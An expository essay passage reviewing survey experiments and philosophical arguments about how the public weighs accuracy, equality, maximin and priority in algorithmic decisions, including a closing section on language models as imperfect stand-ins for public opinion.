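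Doubling the stated cost of reaching a Spanish speaker hardly changed the answers in the food-stamp survey, whereas cost had a large effect in the lending surveys. One likely reason is that each participant in the food-stamp survey saw only one level of cost, while those in the lending surveys judged several and would have been more likely to notice the differences.

People can reject the most efficient option without wanting parity. When people in the high-cost version chose between the most applicants and 23 per cent Spanish speakers, about 58 per cent of Republicans chose the most applicants, but many of them preferred a compromise to either. A survey with only those two options would have shown a Republican majority for efficiency, even though a narrow majority gave up at least some of it when offered six options.

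The answers reversed when the researchers asked about individuals. Most people in both parties chose to recruit six English speakers over one Spanish speaker, and most still did when there were only three English speakers. Koenecke and colleagues argue that people do not attach a fixed value to each applicant, because people who did would always want either the most applicants or the most Spanish speakers, and many chose something in between. People seem to care about the overall mix, which a question about one person against several leaves out.

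The reversal in the high-cost version may be partly due to a mismatch between the budget figures and the question about individuals. Moving the whole budget from English to Spanish advertisements would lose 29 English-speaking applicants and gain 10 Spanish-speaking ones, or about three lost for each one gained. The question about individuals put the ratio at six to one, about twice as high.

Some of the support for efficiency may also have been support for English speakers. When the researchers pretended that English speakers cost more to reach, Republicans were still the group most likely to want as many English speakers as possible, though most Republicans did not.

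This survey can't distinguish support for equality from support for maximin either. The service can move money freely between the campaigns, so both aims lead to the same budget, which reaches an equal fraction of each language group.

GetCalFresh afterwards changed its budget to recruit more Spanish speakers, roughly in proportion to their share of people in poverty. The researchers lacked the resources to translate the survey into Spanish or to target people who receive food stamps, so the service acted mainly on the views of people who did not need its help.

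### The gap between groups or the harm to each

A survey can separate dislike of a gap between groups from concern about harm if it varies each group's error rate independently. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, did this with about 9,000 Americans. Each participant compared ten pairs of decision-makers, human or algorithmic, for either bail or bank loan decisions. For bail, participants saw the rate of crime by defendants released by mistake and the percentages of white and minority defendants wrongly kept in jail. For loans, they saw the default rate and the percentages of white and minority applicants wrongly refused.

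The table shows how much a one-percentage-point rise in each figure changed a decision-maker's chance of being chosen, with the other figures held constant.

| A rise of one point in | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Crime or default rate | −1.1 points | −4.3 points |
| Wrongful decisions about white people | −0.6 points | −2.6 points |
| Wrongful decisions about minorities | −0.8 points | −3.6 points |
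| Gap between the two groups | −0.2 points | −0.8 points |

Participants cared least about the gap between the two groups. In the bail case, they valued closing a 20-point gap about as much as lowering both groups' rates of wrongful jailing by 3 points.

These figures also show that participants, on average, supported closing a gap by helping the worse-treated group but opposed levelling down, which closes it only by harming the other group. Suppose the rate of wrongful jailing is 20 percentage points higher for minority defendants than for white ones. A decision-maker who raised the white rate to match would lose 12 points of support for the increase and regain 4 for closing the gap, a net loss of 8. One who instead lowered the minority rate by 20 percentage points would gain 16 points of support for the reduction and 4 for closing the gap.

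Respondents were not following maximin either. When minority defendants have the higher rate, lowering it by one point also narrows the gap by one point, and together these changes add about 1 point of support. Lowering the white rate by one point widens the gap, so it adds only about 0.4. The worse-treated group therefore counts about two and a half times as much as the other, and the ratio for loans is nearly the same. Under maximin, the better-treated group would count for nothing. The result is closer to the priority view, although some of the extra weight reflected minority status rather than worse treatment. When white defendants had the higher rate, they counted only about a third more than minority defendants.

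One weakness is that the survey never displayed the gap, so participants had to subtract one rate from the other, and some may not have done so. But the introduction had told them that unequal rates raise concerns about discrimination, and participants who had degrees or spent longer on the survey gave the gap no more weight than others did.

Participants applied much the same standards to people and algorithms. They preferred a human to an algorithm with the same range of performance, by 7.6 percentage points for bail and 4.3 for loans, but they did not care more about the gap when an algorithm produced it.

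### Political and racial divisions

Choices differed greatly by party in the lending, insurance and health care study. Mourali and colleagues estimate that Democrats chose the equal impact algorithm 66 per cent of the time, independents 54 per cent and Republicans 33 per cent. In the second study, the figures were 66, 41 and 34 per cent. Supporters of both parties still took accuracy into account. Democrats favoured the more accurate algorithm when equal impact reduced accuracy by 20 points, and Republicans were evenly divided when it reduced accuracy by only 5.

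In the first study, 62 per cent of women chose equal impact, compared with 49 per cent of men, as did 66 per cent of Black participants, compared with 54 per cent of white participants. Mourali and colleagues suggest that self-interest may partly explain these gaps.

Bansak and Paulson found much smaller political differences. Democrats gave more weight to wrongful decisions about minorities than to those about white people, while Republicans weighted both equally, but the two groups otherwise ranked their priorities similarly. The survey listed results and did not ask anyone to choose between "equal treatment" and "equal impact". Those terms resemble the two sides of a familiar American political argument, so a survey that used them may have encouraged people to answer along party lines.

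People also disagree about which groups deserve help. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) described a hiring or bail algorithm to 1,193 Americans. The researchers call the algorithm fair if it was equally likely to recommend similar people whatever their group, affirmative if it gave priority to historically marginalised groups, and discriminatory if it gave priority to historically privileged ones. The descriptions did not use the words "affirmative" or "discriminatory".

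People of every political leaning and racial group approved of the fair algorithm and condemned the discriminatory one, but they disagreed about the affirmative one. In hiring, liberals rated it as highly as the fair algorithm, while conservatives rated it as badly as the discriminatory one. In the bail case, views of the affirmative algorithm differed significantly by race but not by political leaning. Non-white participants rated it as highly as the fair algorithm, while white participants rated it as badly as the discriminatory one.

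Lima and colleagues think this is partly because people differ over who is marginalised. When asked who is, 82 per cent of participants named racial minorities, but white participants in the bail study were less likely to do so. Liberals named more kinds of group than conservatives did. Telling participants beforehand that hiring or bail had historically been unjust made no difference to their ratings.

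In the study by Lima and colleagues, "fair" meant that similar people had the same chance, not that groups had equal outcomes or equal error rates. An equal treatment algorithm of the kind Mourali and colleagues describe could be fair in this sense and still wrongly refuse many more women than men. The broad agreement that Lima and colleagues found was therefore about equal treatment, and it gives little support to parity constraints.

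### How the question changes the answer

The kind of decision has little effect on how people weigh accuracy against equality. Support for equal impact was 55 per cent in lending, 54 per cent in insurance and 52 per cent in health care. It rose by only 3 points when respondents were told that a wrong refusal would have severe rather than moderate consequences, and did not change when they were told that the loan or treatment was scarce.

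The domain mattered more when fairness competed with another value. Bosri and colleagues also asked people to choose between avoiding bias and protecting privacy. The privacy risk was that an employee could find out whose sensitive data had trained the algorithm. In the hiring case, 76 per cent of participants prioritised avoiding bias, as did 63 per cent in the prison case. In the mortgage case, 60 per cent prioritised privacy. But the sensitive information was a criminal record in the hiring case and membership of a minority in the mortgage case, so it is hard to know whether people were responding to the decision or to the kind of information at risk.

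People also give fairness a higher priority when asked about it directly than when they have to choose. In Bansak and Paulson's bail survey, 26 per cent named fairness between groups as their top priority, and 20 per cent named avoiding wrongful jailing. Yet when the same people chose between decision-makers, the rates of wrongful jailing influenced them much more than the gap between groups did. They may support fairness in principle but give it up when it conflicts with other goals, or they may have given the answer they thought was expected. A poll that asks only whether algorithms should be fair will probably overstate how much people would sacrifice for fairness. Weidinger and colleagues' harvest experiment raised a similar concern, since the veil of ignorance had no significant effect once the principles had neutral labels.

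Leading people through a decision in steps can also change which measure of fairness they prefer. Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) had 109 science and engineering students in Zurich judge an algorithm that assigned unemployed people to a job-coaching programme. The algorithm favoured white job seekers over Black ones, but the size of the gap depended on what the students compared.

Half the students picked one of four measures. The others decided who benefits from coaching: everyone who receives it, only those who then find a job, or everyone for whom the prediction is correct. They then decided whether to compare all job seekers or only those whom coaching would help find work. The two answers determined their measure.

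| Measure | White and Black job seekers (%) | Chosen without guidance | Chosen with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 77 and 72 | 19 | 6 |
| Received coaching | 88 and 67 | 14 | 8 |
| Received coaching, among those it would help into work | 78 and 69 | 17 | 31 |
| Received coaching and found a job, among all job seekers | 69 and 46 | 4 | 10 |

The third measure, equal opportunity, became much more popular with guidance. Kandul and colleagues conclude that thinking about benefits and who deserves them changes people's preferences. But the steps themselves could have produced the same shift, because three of the six possible combinations of answers led to equal opportunity. If all 55 students had answered at random, about 27 or 28 would have ended up with equal opportunity and about 9 with each of the other measures. The actual results are too close to these numbers to show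 whether the students reflected carefully or guessed.

The students all judged the same decisions, but their choice of measure was also linked to how fair they found the programme. After calculating the figures for their chosen measure, students who had compared correct predictions rated the programme's fairness 4.2 out of 7 on average, while those who had compared how many people received coaching and found a job rated it 2.5.

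### Dividing goods between people

Maximin is more popular when people divide goods or choose something for a small group. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2025) reviews several such studies. Gates and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose an item for a group to share when its members had different tastes. Participants consistently chose the maximin option, even over several rounds. Gal and colleagues (2016) studied flatmates dividing rooms and rent, which can often be done in several ways that leave nobody wanting to swap. People found such a division significantly fairer if it also made the least satisfied flatmate as well off as possible.

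Maximin probably has more appeal in these choices than in most decisions about algorithms. Only a few people are involved, so helping the least satisfied person can't impose losses on thousands of others, and no one has earned a greater right to the best room or to choose the shared item.

People often accept unequal shares when something about the recipients seems to justify them. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, an early study in this field, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2020) asked Americans how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants with different repayment records. The officer could give everything to the better payer, divide the money equally, or divide it in proportion to the applicants' repayment rates. If the rates were 90 and 10 per cent, a proportional split would be $45,000 and $5,000.

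Participants rated splitting the money in proportion to the applicants' repayment rates as fairer than splitting it equally, except when the rates were nearly the same, at 55 and 50 per cent. They also rated giving all the money to a much better payer as fairer than an equal split if he was Black, but not if he was white. Saxena and colleagues found a similar pattern for women and men, and interpret both results as a sign of support for affirmative action.

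In an experiment by Hosseini and colleagues, participants played pirates dividing treasure. They were more likely to regard their share as fair if they could see what everyone else had received but not how much the others valued it. They were also more likely to regard it as fair when asked whether it was acceptable than when offered a chance to swap it. About 85 per cent accepted a share worth at least their proportion of the whole, and 78 per cent accepted one that could fall short by up to the value of one item, though this difference could be due to chance. Participants were judging their own shares, and most swaps seem to have been selfish, so this is weaker evidence about impartial fairness than the choices people make for others.

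### Comparing all three objectives

None of these studies offered minimax, equality and the best total as three separate options. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a survey about cancer detection. In one example, a model trained only on Race A is right 88 per cent of the time, and one trained only on Race B 78 per cent. Participants rated the fairness of three systems that would serve both groups, with accuracies of (88, 88), (83, 83) and (88, 78).

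People rated equal systems as fairer when the separate models were equally accurate, but when the separate models differed in accuracy, people gave the highest average rating to the system that preserved the gap. That system rated significantly higher than the (83, 83) system, but its lead over the (88, 88) system was weaker and could be due to chance.

Concern for equality, the worst-off group or the total can't explain these ratings, because the first system, (88, 88), is best by all three standards. It is as accurate as the third for Race A and 10 points more accurate for Race B. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the separate models' results as a starting point and judged the joint system's fairness by whether it preserved them. Some may also have doubted that anyone could build the first system. Participants were also rating fairness rather than saying which system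 a hospital should use, and a patient from Race B could think the third system perfectly fair and still want the first.

The comparison between (83, 83) and (88, 78) is more informative. If the groups are equally large, both systems have the same average accuracy, so a utilitarian would have no preference. Equality and maximin both favour (83, 83), but participants rated it less fair. They seem to have accepted a gap they believed reflected a real difference in how hard the cancers were to detect. The preference was clearest when the group with the less accurate model had supplied more training data, so a shortage of data couldn't explain its lower accuracy. When that group had supplied less data, participants' ratings of the two systems did not differ significantly.

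Of the 380 people who started this study, only 85 passed all the checks, and most described themselves as fairly knowledgeable about machine learning. The general public might be less ready to accept that a gap is unavoidable.

A better survey would present three versions of the scan software from the earlier example: the one with the lowest average error (5, 10, 30), the minimax one (12, 18, 24), and the equal one (26, 26, 26). It would also need to explain why group C's scans are harder to read, and ask some people what is fair and others which version the health service should use.

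## Whether public preference should decide the objective

Even after a perfect survey, the health service would have to decide what to do with the result. Suppose most people, fully informed, preferred the scan software with errors of (5, 10, 30), but the service had planned to use the minimax version, with errors of (12, 18, 24). The service might switch because the public has a right to decide. It might treat the result as evidence that minimax is less just than it had thought. Or it might keep minimax because it believes its duty to group C doesn't depend on how many people agree.

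### The right to an equal say

Public services have to act even though people disagree about justice. Christiano argues in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* that a democratic assembly treats people as equals by giving each an equal say in collective decisions. An official who overrode the assembly because she had a better theory of justice would give her own judgment more weight than everyone else's.

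Other arguments for democracy appeal to its results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* gives the example of African Americans, who secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the right to vote in 1965. It also discusses the Marquis de Condorcet's theorem. If 1,001 people vote independently and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 99.9 per cent of the time, but if each has a 45 per cent chance, the majority will almost certainly be wrong. Voters are also not independent if they have all read the same misleading description, and the wording of surveys about algorithms has changed people's answers considerably.

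A survey has a weaker claim to authority than a vote because respondents usually haven't heard the other side and don't expect their answers to bind anyone. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, point out that a law can be legitimate without public support if the public took part in making it, for example by electing the legislators. They count public support as a reason for a policy that other reasons can outweigh. On this view, a legislature that chose minimax after a public debate would have more authority than a ministry that followed a poll.

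Majority voting can be harder on a minority than maximising total welfare, because it counts how many people gain but not how much anyone gains or loses. If everyone voted for the software that served their own group best, A and B would outvote C and choose errors of (5, 10, 30) over (12, 18, 24). They would also choose (11, 17, 40) over (12, 18, 24), gaining one point each while C lost 16. The average error would rise from 18 to 22.7, so a utilitarian would object as well.

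If the groups stay the same, C may lose every such vote. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that majority rule then conflicts with political equality, one of democracy's own commitments. Christiano thinks the principle that gives everyone an equal say also supports liberal rights and an economic minimum, so a democratic assembly has no authority to take these away. This limit, like a floor constraint, leaves the majority free to choose almost any objective above the minimum.

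People may also get used to being badly served. If C's members have always had unreliable diagnoses, they may not expect or ask for anything better. They still have an equal say, but the argument that democracy protects people's interests is weaker when people don't press for what they need.

### Considered judgments as evidence

Public opinion could matter even if it had no authority, because people's moral judgments may be evidence about what is just. Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium uses judgments in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it begins with considered judgments, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and don't stand to gain or lose. People then look for principles that would explain these judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, either can change. In the wide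 version, which Rawls favoured, people also consider rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant findings from other fields, and they stop when everything fits together.

The experiments on earnings show how this might work. Most people let a more productive worker keep more of a fixed sum, which conflicts with maximin. A defender of maximin could restrict the principle to major institutions, so that it doesn't cover small bonuses. Or she could discount the judgment, since people who reward effort often don't account for the circumstances that encouraged or discouraged it. The method doesn't determine which she should do. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, which proposes a public version of the method for decisions such as who gets an organ or a ventilator, admits that this is still unclear.

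Savulescu and colleagues take a method that Rawls described for one person's reflection and extend it to the public, using the Moral Machine study as their example. In that study, millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They preferred to save more lives, but also to save people of high social status and people of a healthy weight. Savulescu and colleagues think some preferences, such as a preference for saving one's own ethnic group, should have no influence on policy, however strong they are.

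They also argue against leaving the public out. Moral theories disagree, and most rest partly on intuitions about cases. If policymakers ignored the public's intuitions, they would be relying on those of a few philosophers, whose backgrounds may be unusual and whose judgments also change with how a case is described. The political theorist Alice Baderin proposes using the public's judgments about particular cases but not its theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this has an advantage because a philosopher who already believes in a principle may interpret every case through it, while most people have no such principle to defend.

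Savulescu and colleagues give public attitudes more weight where reasonable people disagree than where there is an ethical consensus. Reasonable people seem to disagree about whether to choose minimax or the highest average, so public judgments would carry considerable weight. But people would have to understand the options first, and many survey answers are too hasty to count as considered judgments.

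Reflection can correct for prejudice and low expectations, but only if someone notices them. A patient who has adapted to poor care may be calm, confident and sincere when she says it is good enough. Other people would need evidence about how her expectations formed before they could reasonably discount what she says.

### Justice that does not depend on opinion

The political philosopher David Miller gives public opinion a larger role. As Baderin, Busen and colleagues explain in *Who cares what the people think?*, he thinks people's existing beliefs help determine what the principles of justice are. *Facts, principles, and global justice* objects that this risks favouring the status quo. If people in the 60-country experiment accepted inequality because they were used to it, an unjust distribution could produce the opinions that seem to justify it.

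The argument that justice is independent of opinion is short:

1. Large majorities once believed that women should be subordinate to men.
2. They were wrong at the time, and did not become wrong only when opinion changed.
3. So a majority's belief that something is just does not make it just.

It is hard to deny that a group can be owed something the majority votes against, and this protects minorities in principle. If a health service owes group C a better diagnosis, it still owes it after C loses the vote. But it doesn't follow that the service owes C a minimax objective. Rawls, Harsanyi and Parfit all claimed to describe what morality requires, and they disagreed. An official who acts on her own theory may be imposing a mistake, with no election to correct it. She also has to be careful about dismissing people's wishes as the result of deprivation, since a patient who asks for less may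 value other things more.

A person can hold that justice does not depend on opinion and still accept democratic authority, because what is right is a separate question from who may decide. For example, a citizen can believe a law is unjust, accept that the legislature had the right to pass it, and campaign to change it.

### What benefit claimants want

Even people who want to vote in the interests of others may not know what they want. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, *Nature Communications*, 2025) tested this with 3,249 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The study concerns software that decides benefit claims faster than public servants but wrongly refuses more people.

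In one study, 987 Americans, a fifth of them welfare claimants, rated whether they would prefer a public servant or an AI program to handle claims. The AI program was one to six weeks faster than the usual eight weeks but made 5 to 30 per cent more wrongful refusals, which gave 36 combinations of speed and error. Participants rated each combination from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). About half answered for themselves, and the rest answered as they thought the other group, claimants or non-claimants, would.

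The British study had 1,462 participants, about half of whom received Universal Credit, a benefit for people with low incomes. The usual wait was four weeks. Participants earned a small bonus each time they accurately predicted the other group's average rating.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wrongful refusals accepted for a decision one week sooner | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
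| Claimants' ratings of AI, compared with non-claimants' | 5.9 points lower | 5.7 points lower |
| Non-claimants' predictions of claimants' ratings | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |
| Claimants' predictions of non-claimants' ratings | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low (not significant) |

Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide, and non-claimants underestimated the difference. In the British study, non-claimants who had claimed other benefits before or knew someone who was claiming predicted claimants' views no better than other non-claimants did. Telling people that claimants could appeal to a public servant did not significantly change their ratings.

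In a further study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs that differed in speed and wrongful refusals. Claimants gave accuracy about 9 per cent less weight than non-claimants did, and speed only about half as much, which suggests that claimants are not more afraid of mistakes. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about both. Claimants judged non-claimants' interest in speed fairly well but underestimated their interest in accuracy.

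The 6-point difference between claimants and non-claimants is small on a 100-point scale, and both groups preferred faster and more accurate systems. But an average over the whole population would largely hide this difference. In the American study, the average was about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' view and 4.7 points from the claimants'. Dong and colleagues recommend involving potential claimants in designing these systems instead of relying on other people's empathy.

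Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment create a difficulty for reflective equilibrium because they exclude people who stand to gain or lose. Applied strictly, they would exclude claimants from a discussion of benefits, although claimants know most about what a wrongful refusal does to someone. In a study of disadvantage, the philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit instead interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, and revised their own theory in response.

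Claimants' wishes alone don't settle which objective to use, since other people pay for the benefits. Dong and colleagues also didn't ask how wrongful refusals should be spread among groups of claimants, so their study doesn't show whether claimants would choose minimax.

### A weighted sum of accuracy and fairness

If the public is to have a say, someone must decide what to ask it. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues that people should debate how much each measure of accuracy or fairness matters, but not how to combine the measures. He thinks a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955 settles the combination. Kinney imagines one advocate for each measure, who cares about nothing else, and assumes the following:

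1. Each advocate compares uncertain prospects by the expected value of a utility function, u, defined on her measure.
2. The overall evaluation, V, also compares prospects by expected value.
3. If every advocate is indifferent between two prospects, the overall evaluation is indifferent too.

V must therefore be a weighted sum, V = α + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …, with a constant α and weights w₁, w₂, and so on. A case with two advocates shows why. Let (1, 0) mean that an algorithm scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for fairness. One coin toss leads to (1, 1) or (0, 0), and another leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1).

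1. Under either toss, each advocate has an even chance of 1 or 0, so both are indifferent.
2. The overall evaluation must then be indifferent as well, so V(1, 1) + V(0, 0) = V(1, 0) + V(0, 1).
3. Rearranging gives V(1, 1) − V(0, 1) = V(1, 0) − V(0, 0). Extra accuracy is therefore worth the same however fair the algorithm is.
4. Each advocate is also indifferent between a certain score of 0.5 and an even chance of 0 or 1. So going from 0 to 0.5 must add as much to V as going from 0.5 to 1.

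In a weighted sum, each measure contributes a fixed amount per unit of utility. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Kinney leaves them, and the shape of the utility functions, to moral and political debate.

A defender of maximin would reject the assumption about indifference. If V is the lower of the two scores, the toss between (1, 1) and (0, 0) has an expected value of 0.5, while the toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is certain to give 0. The advocates see no difference between the tosses beforehand, but the second always leaves one of them with nothing. The philosophers Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue that we should judge such prospects by how people will fare once the uncertainty is over.

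Kinney concedes that this objection is powerful when the utilities are the well-being of real people. He replies that his advocates are imaginary, so nobody is wronged when one of them does badly. This reply is fair if the measures are overall accuracy and a gap in error rates. But if a designer uses accuracy for groups A, B and C as three separate measures, each advocate represents real patients, and the objection applies again. The theorem therefore can't show that minimax is mistaken. A defender of minimax could even accept the weighted sum, include accuracy for the worst-off group as one of the measures, and give it all the weight.

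Kinney illustrates the formula with COMPAS scores for 7,212 defendants. He uses two measures of accuracy, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which both compare predicted probabilities with what happened. He measures fairness among people who did not reoffend. COMPAS gave the Black defendants in this group an average chance of reoffending of nearly 44 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the others, a gap of 14.5 percentage points.

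He first sets each utility to 1 divided by the size of the error or gap, then tries ln(1 ÷ gap) for the gap's utility. The table shows the overall value of COMPAS under different weights.

| Weights | Value with 1 ÷ gap | Value with ln(1 ÷ gap) |
|---|---|---|
| All on the Brier score | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| All on the logarithmic score | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| All on the fairness measure | 6.90 | 1.93 |
| One third on each | 3.48 | 1.82 |

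COMPAS looks best to someone who cares only about fairness under the first utility function, and to someone who cares only about the Brier score under the logarithmic one. The first result is odd, because COMPAS is well known for its unfairness. These numbers mean little by themselves, because the utilities are on different scales, and Kinney says the formula is mainly for comparing algorithms.

Suppose a rival algorithm had a slightly worse Brier error, 0.50 instead of 0.459, but a gap of only 0.05. Counting only error and gap, the rival is better if fairness gets more than about 1.3 per cent of the weight under the first function, or about 14 per cent under the logarithm. Asking the public for weights would therefore be useless unless people knew what scale the weights applied to.

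### Language models as stand-ins for the public

Surveying people is slow and expensive, so a designer might ask a language model to predict their answers. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, compared four models from 2024 with people who had answered the same questions in a 2007 study. The task was to find the fairest way to divide a few indivisible goods, sometimes along with money, among people who valued them differently. The researchers gave each model each of the ten questions 100 times.

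In one of their examples, two people share three goods. Throwing one good away can give each person a benefit of 35. Sharing out all three can give them 45 and 65, which is the highest minimum, or 80 and 40, the highest total. The equal division leaves both people worse off than either alternative.

People often chose equality in allocation problems. In one, 32.6 per cent picked the only perfectly equal division, even though another would have been better for somebody and worse for nobody. GPT-4o picked it once in 100 attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did. In a problem that included money, 55.1 per cent of people used it to make everyone exactly equal. GPT-4o did so in 8 per cent of its answers, and the other models in 2 per cent or fewer. The human answers are some evidence that people will level down, though some people may not have noticed the better division.

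The results changed when the researchers gave the models a list of divisions to choose from. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then picked the equal division more than 80 per cent of the time in one problem, compared with 32.6 per cent of people. Gemini and Llama still hardly ever picked equal divisions. One possible reason for the change, judging by the models' explanations, is that when they devised a division themselves, they tended to hand out goods one at a time to whoever valued them most, which rarely leads to equality. A designer who used GPT-4o to represent the public would have concluded that almost nobody wanted equality or that most people did, depending on the form of the question.

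Newer models still have this problem. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the pirate-treasure questions that 150 people had answered about their own shares. The models' answers matched those of the corresponding person 55 to 67 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest, matched 61 per cent of the time, and Phi-4, a small model, did best. Agreement was highest when a share was very large or very small, which is also when people agreed most with each other.

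Most models had stricter standards than people. They usually accepted a share if nobody else's was worth more to them, but often rejected shares that fell slightly short of such a standard. People accepted those shares about half the time. The models took swaps that would benefit both pirates in more than 80 per cent of cases, while people took them in fewer than half. Some people also made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most models never did. When the researchers trained two models on the human answers, one learned mainly to give the most common answer, and the other became much less accurate on questions about swaps.

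Even a model that always gave the most common answer would be a poor substitute for a public whose members disagree, because it would leave out minorities' views and could not give anyone an equal say. Neither study tested whether models can predict what benefit claimants want, which non-claimants predicted wrongly.

Models may be more useful for helping people reflect. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats human preferences as evidence for how AI should behave, but not as the final standard. It suggests that models could compare principles, produce counterexamples and point out inconsistencies in someone's judgments. It also warns that training models to agree with people could produce a false consensus. If everyone reflected with the help of the same few models, their judgments might converge because of the models and no longer be independent evidence about justice.
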